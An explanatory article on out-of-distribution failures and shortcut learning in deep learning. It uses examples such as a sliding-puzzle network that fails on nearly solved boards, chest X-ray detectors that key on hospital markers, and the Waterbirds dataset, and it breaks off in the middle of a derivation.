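# Out-of-distribution failures in deep learning, and the difference between fitting a task and understanding it

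## What it means to fit a task, and how a change in the data can reveal it

An out-of-distribution failure is an error that a machine-learning model makes on inputs unlike its training data, even though it does well on inputs similar to that data. Some of these errors occur on cases that people find easy. For example, a classifier may label thousands of new photographs correctly but fail to recognize a cow because the cow is standing on a beach. Many researchers take such errors as evidence that the model fitted its examples without understanding the task, but others think this conclusion is too hasty. Judging between these views requires some terms, most of which are defined using the average error that training reduces.

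### Error on a distribution

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "cow". Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the network examples with known labels, uses a loss function to measure how wrong each output is, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, but training requires a smoother version.

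The examples come from a training distribution $P$, a source described by how often each kind of example occurs. If $X$ is a random input from that source and $Y$ its correct label, then the quantity to make small is

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

the expected loss $\ell$ of the model $f$ under $P$. With the 0-or-1 loss, it is simply the share of examples from $P$ that $f$ gets wrong. Nobody can compute it exactly, so developers set aside some of the data at random before training and measure the average loss there. This held-out test catches memorisation, because a network that had merely stored its training photographs would do badly on new ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a good result as a kind of contract about the model's average performance on future data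 from $P$. Fitting a task means keeping that contract, by whatever rule.

Fitting a task on $P$ places no requirement on how a model behaves outside $P$. If two rules give the same output on every input that $P$ produces, they have the same loss on every example. $R_P$ is therefore the same for both, and no test set from $P$ can distinguish them, however large.

Suppose half the photographs in a collection show cows, always on grass, and the other half show other things, never with grass. One rule labels a photograph "cow" if it contains a cow's shape, and another does so if it contains grass. Both score 100% on the training photographs and on held-out ones. On a new source $Q$ of photographs showing cows on sand, the shape rule still scores 100% but the grass rule scores 0%; in symbols, $R_Q(f_{\text{shape}})=0$ and $R_Q(f_{\text{grass}})=1$. The difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution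 shift. A cow on sand is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that $P$ produces it rarely or never, and a cow on grass is in-distribution.

The grass rule could go unnoticed even if the collection contained a few exceptions. If 1% of the cows had stood on sand, the rule would get 0.5% of all the photographs wrong, or about five in a test set of a thousand. A developer who saw a score of 99.5% would have little reason to worry.

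Collecting more photographs from the same source does not help either. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for causal models in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Any learning method's worst-case error on altered inputs is at least half the largest disagreement between the rules that still fit the data. For inputs that the source never produces, this lower bound stays the same as the sample grows. They also trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of three digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. When the experimenters edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time, as often as labels based on the ink would have.

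The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial tagging service on photographs. The service tagged a cow on a pasture as "cow" with 99% confidence, but for cows on a beach its top five tags included "beach" and "water" and not "cow". A few photographs prove little. The main experiment used 57,868 images from automatic wildlife cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest. The classifier got 19% of animal images wrong at the sites where it had trained and 41% wrong at new sites in the same region. Cropping each image to the animal, which removes most of the scenery, reduced the errors to 8% and 20%. The error rate still more than doubled at new sites, so the scenery cannot be the whole explanation. Other conditions, such as lighting, also vary between sites, so a drop in accuracy after a shift doesn't by itself show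 what caused it.

### Two ways for the data to change

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separate two kinds of shift. They distinguish the features that settle the label, such as an animal's shape, from incidental ones such as colour or background. Let $z$ be a value of an incidental feature, and let $p$ and $q$ be its probabilities in training and in testing. In a correlation shift, $z$ turns up on both sides but goes with different labels. In a diversity shift, $z$ turns up on one side only. Their measures are

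$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y \big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

where $\mathcal T$ holds the values that occur on both sides and $\mathcal S$ those that occur on one. Both measures run from 0 to 1. The usual example of a broken correlation is Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where colour predicts the label in training and the link reverses in the test. For a region that training never covered, *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) offers a plain case: train on orchids, poppies and roses as the examples of "flower", then test on sunflowers and tulips.

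The cow on sand can be either kind of shift. If the training photographs included empty beaches, sand went with "no cow", and the new photographs break that correlation. If the training photographs included no sand, the new ones contain a feature that was absent from training. When an experimenter changes only one correlation and the model's answers follow the old one, the model was very probably using it. Failure on inputs with new features is harder to interpret, because training did not directly constrain the model's outputs for them, and a model that does track cow shape could still fail because of unfamiliar glare. The remedies differ too. Ye and colleagues found that most methods designed to improve OOD performance beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift.

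### What counts as a shortcut

The grass rule is a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They reach this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. Some rules get the training examples right. Some of those, but not a memorised answer key, also get held-out examples from the same distribution right. A few of those still work when the incidental features change. These include the intended rule, which the designers meant the model to learn, but not shortcuts.

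Their toy experiment shows that training data may do little to determine which solution a network learns. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network could solve this task by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned location, and it fell to guessing once the experimenters moved the shapes around. Nothing in the training images showed that shape was the right cue; people just tend to sort by shape. A convolutional network, whose design makes it hard to use position, could not have learned this shortcut. So what a network learns depends on its design, the data, and which cue is easier to pick up in training.

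The definition depends on someone choosing which rule is the intended one and which changes are fair. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Other researchers have looked for a less subjective definition but have not yet agreed on one. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, present two alternatives alongside the OOD definition. On the causal view, a feature is a shortcut when its correlation with the label is not causal, and is therefore unreliable once the process that generates the data changes. On the robustness view, a feature is a shortcut when tiny adversarial changes to the input destroy it. The two views can disagree about the same feature. Grass does not make an animal a cow, so it is a shortcut on the causal view, even for a farmer whose cows never leave the pasture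 and for whom the rule never fails. On the robustness view it arguably is not a shortcut, since a meadow is among the visual features that are hardest to destroy with tiny changes.

Their own proposal compares two features using pairs of inputs on which the features conflict. One feature counts as a shortcut relative to the other if the model's mistakes follow it more. They prove that whenever a fully correct feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut relative to it. The definition therefore seems too broad to be of much use here, because it makes "shortcut" mean nearly the same thing as "mistake".

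*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) instead splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks during training, but carries none in deployment. Under this definition, the grass in the cow example doesn't qualify as a shortcut, even though it is the textbook case, because shape alone already determines every training label and grass adds no information. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that criticizes the field for mostly using these terms informally, argues that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, as it is with the cows. The working definition that still holds is close to the 2020 one, in which a shortcut is a rule that works on the training distribution and fails when an incidental regularity in that distribution breaks.

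### Many rules, one score

Some failures do fit the narrower definition. D'Amour and colleagues cite an example of what they call a structural failure, a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink recorded the doctor's judgment, which may have drawn on information missing from the photograph. The most accurate model on that training distribution therefore has to use the ink, and every well-trained model should share the defect.

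With cows on grass, however, the shape rule and the grass rule score equally well, so the score gives no reason to choose one over the other. This problem is called underspecification. A training procedure could return many different models with nearly the same $R_P(f)$, and something arbitrary determines which one it returns.

In a simple epidemic model, different parameter values can fit the same early data but predict different peaks. The model depends on the rate $\beta$ at which infected people transmit the disease and the average number of days $D$ they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts reveal only that difference. The growth rate is 0.3 a day both when $\beta=0.5$ and $D=5$ and when $\beta=0.4$ and $D=10$, but the first epidemic peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once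 and the second with about 40%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of $\beta$ and $D$ that fit the early data identically but gave peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The starting guess for $D$ determined which pair the fitting procedure returned.

To look for the same thing in deep learning, they trained the image classifier ResNet-50 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They then stress-tested the trained models on ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial corruption and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. These tests were less targeted than the most precise stress tests, which use inputs on which the intended rule and a suspected shortcut give different answers.

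| Test | Mean accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

Copies of the model that scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs varied more in their scores on pixelated ones, and a copy's ordinary score hardly predicted its score on corrupted images. Two copies also disagreed more often on ObjectNet, where they gave different answers for 50.9% of photographs, compared with about 24.5% of ImageNet photographs of the object types the two datasets share.

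Pixelation lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 points, far more than the copies differed from one another. Most of the failure was common to all 50, so the choice of seed cannot explain it. The differences between copies do show that the ImageNet score did not fully determine how a copy would handle pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator because new seeds sample only a few of the models that training could have produced.

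Other systems showed the effect too. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. One hundred versions of the language model BERT, trained to rate how similar two sentences are, all agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But on sentences that swapped a profession for "a man" or "a woman", some versions relied far more than others on gender stereotypes. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

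Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a task where the competing rules could be written down in advance, which was not possible for the systems above. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of brackets. One rule checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones, and the other checks that the brackets nest properly. The two rules gave the same answer on every training string. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but does not nest properly. One group of models accepted nearly all of these strings, as the counting rule would, and another mostly rejected them, as the nesting rule would.

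A third, smaller group of models judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. That rule gets half the negative training examples wrong, so these models cannot have been using it on the training distribution. A shift in the data can therefore sometimes trigger behaviour that ordinary inputs never did, rather than expose a single rule, right or wrong, that the model was already using.

### Predicting and understanding

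Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, describe the problem as a gap between the information in a dataset and the information needed to perform a task as desired. Their clearest experiment uses collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four tiles predict the label perfectly. Each of four tests keeps one tile informative and randomises the rest. An ordinarily trained network scored 99.8% when the handwritten digit was the informative tile, but about 50%, which is chance, when it was the house number or the vehicle. Retraining with new seeds would not have revealed the other ways to fit the data, because ordinary training kept settling on the same tile.

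So they trained several networks together and penalised them for responding to the same changes in the image, while keeping them sensitive to changes that occur in natural pictures. With eight networks and some further tuning, the best network for each test averaged 84.8%, against 85.5% for networks trained directly on the test conditions. But they needed labelled examples from the new conditions to pick the best network for each test, because they could not identify it from in-distribution scores. They add that a model may also pass one OOD test by luck and fail the next.

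"Understanding" in the paper's title refers only to roughly which features a model treats as the basis of the task, and the paper describes the four tiles as four equally valid ways of understanding it. A network that reads only the handwritten digit can therefore fail a test without having misunderstood anything in its training data. A person who saw the same collages without instructions might also read only the digit.

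Geirhos and colleagues warn against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score. It is also a mistake to deny that a model has the ability because of an error with another cause, such as blur or a label that nobody specified. A score can fall after a shift in the data for any of these reasons, so the fall alone does not show that the model never understood the task.

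## A puzzle solver that fails on the easiest boards

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until they run in order from 1 to 15. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a small neural network that could solve almost any random scramble but failed on a board that needed a single move. Bhatia trained the network on data he generated himself, so the training distribution is known.

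### A million solutions, written as sentences

The network was a GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT. A GPT takes a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and gives a probability for each token that could come next. Bhatia therefore encoded the puzzle using a vocabulary of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each sequence begins with 16 tokens that list the starting board square by square. The tokens after that list the tiles that slide, in order. The tile is enough to identify each move because it can only slide into the one empty square. A full stop marks the solved board.

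Bhatia drew a million random starting boards, had an ordinary program (the "teacher") solve each one, and trained the network to predict the next token of the resulting sentences. The network started from random weights, and its training data contained no human language and no statement of the rules or the goal. To make it play, he gave it the 16 tokens of a new board and took its most probable next token as each move until the game ended.

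Before training, most of the network's moves were physically impossible. After training, it solved 99.9% of random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, it repeated every one of the teacher's moves. It solved two more by another route and failed on the other two. One of the solutions shown takes 88 moves. If that length is typical, the network chose a different move from the teacher about once in 66,000 moves.

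Memorisation cannot explain this. The puzzle has $16!/2 = 10{,}461{,}394{,}944{,}000$ solvable boards, and a million is about one ten-millionth of them. The expected number of test boards that also began a training sentence is therefore

$$3{,}000 \times \frac{10^6}{1.05\times 10^{13}} \approx 0.0003.$$

The training sentences also pass through other boards on the way to the solution, but at 88 moves each, they still cover less than 0.001% of all boards. The network must have learned something that carries over from one scramble to another. As Bhatia remarks, most people would say a human who played like this knew how to solve the puzzle, and might even say the human understood it.

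He then gave the network a board one move from solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that was not next to the empty square. It lost in the same way on a board that was already solved, where the right output was an immediate full stop. The network gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so checking for low confidence would not have caught them.

### Why training left out the easy boards

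Random boards are almost never close to solved. On average, only about one tile in a random arrangement sits in its proper place. Most random boards need at least 30 moves even with perfect play, and only about one in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution. A million random boards should therefore contain

$$10^6 \times \frac{1}{3\times 10^6} \approx 0.33$$

boards that easy. The chance that the training set had none at all as a starting board is $e^{-1/3}$, or about 72%. For one particular board, such as the solved one, the chance that it started any training sentence is about one in ten million.

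The ordinary test was also unlikely to include these boards, since a sample of 3,000 random boards has about one chance in a thousand of including one within 20 moves of the solution. If the network failed on every such board, its error rate $R_P$ would rise by only 0.0000003, compared with the rate of about 0.0007 estimated from the two failures Bhatia saw.

Bhatia plotted accuracy against difficulty and found that the solver played almost perfectly at difficulties where training boards were plentiful, but its accuracy fell steeply on easier boards. People do worse on harder boards instead. A board one move from solved allows only three legal moves, so anyone who knows what the finished puzzle looks like can consider each of them.

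The number of moves may be an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar a board was to the network, though. The hardest boards are also rare, yet Bhatia reports that the network can solve them. This is probably because a very hard board, written out as tokens, looks much like any other scramble, whereas a board one move from solved lists nearly all the tiles in order.

### Missing coverage or missing understanding

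The network failed on easy boards even though every solution ends by passing through them. Each training sentence reaches a board one move from solved, then gives the right last move and the full stop, and the network did the same at the end of nearly every test game. Training included such boards a million times, but never as a starting position written out in the first 16 tokens.

If the network had worked out the current board from the starting board and the moves so far, and then chosen a move for that board, it would have given the same answer whether a position came at the start or after 87 moves. It did not, so it was either not using that rule or not carrying it out correctly on orderly starting boards. It may have relied partly on other cues that worked equally well in training, such as which tiles had just moved or how far along the sentence was. In the training sentences, the token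 after the starting board was almost certainly always a tile. A network that never put a full stop there would have made no errors in training by doing so, but it would fail when the starting board was already solved, even if it could recognise a solved board later in a game.

Alternatively, the network may have worked out the current board, but by a method that gave the wrong result for orderly starts. It made a few legal moves before it failed, which suggests that it did not immediately lose track of the empty square. To tell whether it had the board wrong or chose a bad move, researchers would have to look inside the network for a representation of the board, as they have done with networks trained on the board game Othello.

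"Missing coverage" and "missing understanding" are therefore compatible explanations here. The network learned a rule narrower than "solve any board", and training never corrected it because of the gap in the data. If understanding the puzzle means being able to apply its goal to any legal position, the network did not understand it. Its skill on scrambled boards was still real, since it extended to thousands of boards the network had never seen.

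The comparison with a child is also not quite fair, because somebody tells the child the goal. A closer human equivalent would be a person who had only studied a million strings of numbers, with no hint that they described a puzzle. That person might not know what to do with a string that began in an unfamiliar way. Bhatia notes that a friend who saw one of the strings might not recognise it as a puzzle.

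The obvious remedy is to add easy boards to the training data, which some methods do by design. *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (2021) trained a 15-puzzle network on 80-move scrambles that start from the solved board, so every scramble passes through boards one, two and three moves away. If Bhatia's network passed his two tests after such a change, that alone would be weak evidence that it understands the puzzle, because only two boards lie one move from the solution and a network could memorise both. A stronger test would be to add only the 95 boards within five moves of the solution and then try the network on boards ten moves away.

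A model can also succeed on the easiest case without being able to solve the puzzle. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained small language models on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping and found the reverse of Bhatia's result. The models succeeded only when the puzzle started in its solved position, and failed every time it required a move.

### General-purpose models on a smaller board

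Outsiders cannot do this kind of accounting for commercial language models, because they don't know how many sliding puzzles the training data contained. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested four of these models on the 8 puzzle, the three-by-three version, which has 181,440 solvable boards and never needs more than 31 moves. The models were not allowed to write or run code, since a short search program would have solved the puzzle. Each model got 50 random boards, ten from each fifth of the difficulty range, and had to give a complete list of moves. Unlike Bhatia's network, the models received the rules and the goal in plain English.

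The models received three versions of the instructions. The first gave only the rules, the goal and the answer format. The second added three worked examples that wrote out the board after each move. The third used the same examples to demonstrate a simple search, which scored each possible move by how far it left the tiles from their proper places. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% of the boards on the first attempt with the search examples. It is a reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. GPT-5-mini solved 8% with the plain instructions and did worse with the examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one board across all three versions, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B solved none.

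For Gemini and Llama, the most common failure was an illegal move. One of Gemini's written solutions shows how this can happen. After seven correct moves, it slid tile 6 down, but the board it wrote next also had tile 2 in a new place, with no move listed for it. From then on, its written board differed from the real one, and its next move was illegal. It continued and wrote that it had reached the goal.

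Schepanowski and Ling then gave each model up to three more attempts at the boards it had failed, starting from the last legal position. When they also explained the error and gave the length of the shortest solution, GPT-5-Thinking's total rose to 68%. Its successful runs averaged 24 minutes and 49 moves, compared with a shortest possible 21 moves. Gemini and GPT-5-mini reached 18%, which they could do without feedback, given only the chance to continue.

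In a final experiment, a program listed the legal moves so that the models no longer had to work them out. The model picked a move, and the program updated the board and prompted it again, up to 50 times. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, while GPT-5-mini mostly moved aimlessly until it reached the move limit. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models are poor at planning as well as at keeping track of the board.

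The zero is hard to take at face value, because GPT-5-Thinking had solved 30% of the same boards without this help. The harness, the software that controls what information a model receives and keeps during a test, had changed too. Each request included the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, but not the boards the model had already visited or any plan it had made. A model could follow the instruction not to undo its last move and still return to an old board several moves later, because nothing in the request identified that board as a repeat. Schepanowski and Ling reply that a model could always have chosen a different legal move, but that answers the objection only for immediate reversals.

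Newer models do far better on a similar task. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) tested seven models, again without tools, on sliding puzzles with fixed obstacles. Each model produced 960 solutions.

| Model | Reached the goal | Legal moves, but not to the goal | Illegal move | Found a shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26.7% |
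| Fable 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 24.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.1% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 14.1% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Sol 5.6 | 83.5% | 14.8% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Luna 5.6 | 60.0% | 35.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 40.5% | 3.4% | 0.8% |

The obstacles make this a different puzzle, so the percentages are not directly comparable with those from 2025. Still, three models made no illegal moves and always reached the goal, and even the weaker ones rarely made illegal moves. The best models seldom found the shortest route, but solving the puzzle doesn't require it.

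Sudoku results have become outdated just as fast. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved none of 200 very hard Sudoku puzzles in April. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of a sample of 50, and GPT-6 Astra solved 68%. Opus 5.5 reached its output length limit on 14 of the 23 puzzles it failed, so those 14 failures are weak evidence that it couldn't solve them.

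These gains bear on an argument in the forum post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, which describes how earlier models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.5 failed on simple tasks, including a sliding puzzle. Its author grants that training on those tasks would fix the failures, but worried that the models' other training had not carried over to something so simple, and so doubted that this kind of architecture could handle any new kind of reasoning. The 2026 scores count against that doubt if the newer models improved through more general training, but not if their developers trained them on sliding puzzles, since the author had already granted that this would work. The scores alone don't show which happened.

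## Chest X-rays and waterbirds, and why training settles on an accidental cue

The sliding-puzzle network failed on boards missing from its training data. A network can also fail because of something in the data, such as an accidental cue that correlates with the right answer. Medical images contain many such cues, since every hospital has its own machines, markers and patients.

### Pneumonia detectors and the source of the X-ray

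Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained three networks on chest X-rays from American hospitals: one on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), one on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and one on both. The NIH supplied 112,120 images and Mount Sinai 42,396. The researchers used another 3,807 images from Indiana University's hospital network only for testing.

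The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

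The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but within either hospital it did about as well as the network trained there alone. Its advantage came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH's.

A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would therefore do well. At those rates, about 91.5% of the pooled test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we pick one image with pneumonia and one without at random, the rule orders them correctly about $0.915\times0.80\approx73\%$ of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the AUC counts these ties as half correct. The AUC is therefore $0.73+0.25/2\approx0.86$, close to the 0.861 that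 Zech and colleagues measured.

A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images. Heat maps showed that the network responded strongly to the metal tokens that technicians place in the frame to mark left and right. The tokens weren't necessary, though, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence.

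To test whether a pneumonia detector uses which hospital an X-ray came from, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
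| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on new images from the same two hospitals. They did not improve on images from Indiana. Their scores there even seem to fall, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences between those scores are uncertain.

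On the training distribution, the hospital is a reasonable cue for pneumonia. A doctor who knew only that a patient was in a ward where a third of X-rays showed pneumonia would also raise her estimate. But that rate is specific to the ward and can differ elsewhere, even though the disease is the same. Mount Sinai's rate also partly reflected how its images were labelled, because the labelling program counted a case as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

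Training and testing at a single hospital would not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand.

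### COVID-19 detectors and the marker in the corner

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme version. Because developers had few X-rays of infected patients early on, many took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Joseph Janizek, who studied these systems at the University of Washington, told the university's Allen School (2021) that such "worst-case confounding" lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

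DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined the NIH's 112,120 images, all negative, with 408 positive images taken from scientific publications and websites. They made a second dataset from two collections in the same region of Spain, which they expected to differ less from each other. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

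The networks reached AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the dataset they were trained on. When DeGrave and colleagues tested them on the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Chance is 0.5, so the networks kept about 53% and 40% of their margin over guessing. The Spanish data showed the same pattern, so taking all the images from one region did not prevent the drop.

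DeGrave and colleagues checked some other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop. It also appeared when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which rules out the explanation that the networks had failed only on infected patients with normal-looking lungs.

To find the cues, the researchers computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. This network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed markers.

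Both methods only suggest what a detector uses, so DeGrave and colleagues edited images directly. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The detector's log-odds for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising its estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The log-odds for the positive image fell only from 10.00 to 4.37, or from a probability of 99.995% to about 98.8%. The markers strongly affected the detector's output for this pair, but it was using other features too.

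Testing at a new hospital can also miss a shortcut. If more men than women have the disease everywhere, a network that uses a patient's sex as a cue will keep part of its score at any hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex in X-rays from new hospitals. They conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from signs of disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the score that remained at the new hospitals came from shortcuts that also worked at the original ones.

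DeGrave thought hospitals were unlikely to have used such systems to diagnose many patients, because laboratory tests were available. Several hospitals had installed one such system, COVID-Net, but the Allen School could not establish whether they used it for patients or only for research.

One remedy is to make the cue useless during training. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia detector trained so that its output carried no information about the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, which often depends on how ill the patient is. It did better than an ordinary detector on X-rays from an outside hospital. But this approach cannot remove an image's source as a cue when source and diagnosis coincide perfectly, as in the COVID-19 datasets, because a network that ignored every difference between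 the sources would also ignore the disease.

Collecting better data seems to help more than changing the network's design. Janizek says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that better data had a "very sizable impact", while design changes had a limited effect. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this. It describes classifiers that each test for one cue, such as the sharpness of the image. They could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three datasets could still contain cues that nobody thought to test for.

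*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 detector's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients, even though they came from the same institution as the first. Collection of the second set continued for almost a year longer, so the patients and the illness may have changed as well as the images.

By 2025, general-purpose models that take both images and text had reached the top of many medical benchmarks, and some of the accidental cues were in the wording of the questions. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from medical questions and found that leading models, including GPT-5, still often answered correctly. Those answers must have come from the text or from general medical knowledge, so the benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they appear to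 be that the models can read X-rays.

### Waterbirds, a cue planted on purpose

An X-ray does not always settle a diagnosis, so a network may predict better by also using which hospital the X-ray came from. It is harder to explain why a network uses a cue when the intended feature would be enough. Researchers study this using images in which they planted the cue.

The best-known such dataset is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues presented in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

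A network trained in the usual way scored 97.3% on images with the same mix of backgrounds as its training set, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had classified all its training images correctly, including the exceptions, so it could not have been using the background alone, but the background still affected its answers to new images.

### Two ways for a linear classifier to absorb the cue

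Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied why models come to rely on accidental cues, using tasks so easy that the usual explanations do not apply. In these tasks the intended feature determines every label, and even a linear classifier can use it.

A two-feature example illustrates the idea. Let $s$ measure how much a bird's shape looks like a waterbird's, with negative values for landbirds, and let $b$ be $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land. A linear classifier computes $ws+vb$ and predicts "waterbird" if the sum is positive. The weight $v$ shows how much the classifier relies on the background.

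Suppose $s$ is exactly $+1$ for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds. With common losses, long enough training approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Birds on their usual background require $w+v\ge1$, and the exceptions require $w-v\ge1$. The smallest weights that satisfy both are $w=1$ and $v=0$. The classifier ignores the background even if 99% of the birds are on the usual one, so a correlation in the data is not enough to explain the failure.

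One thing missing from this example is that some birds are harder to recognise than others. A large group of images will usually include harder cases than a small group. Say that the hardest waterbird on water has a shape score of only 0.5, while the few waterbirds on land all score at least 2, and that landbirds mirror this. The conditions become

$$0.5w+v\ge1 \quad\text{and}\quad 2w-v\ge1.$$

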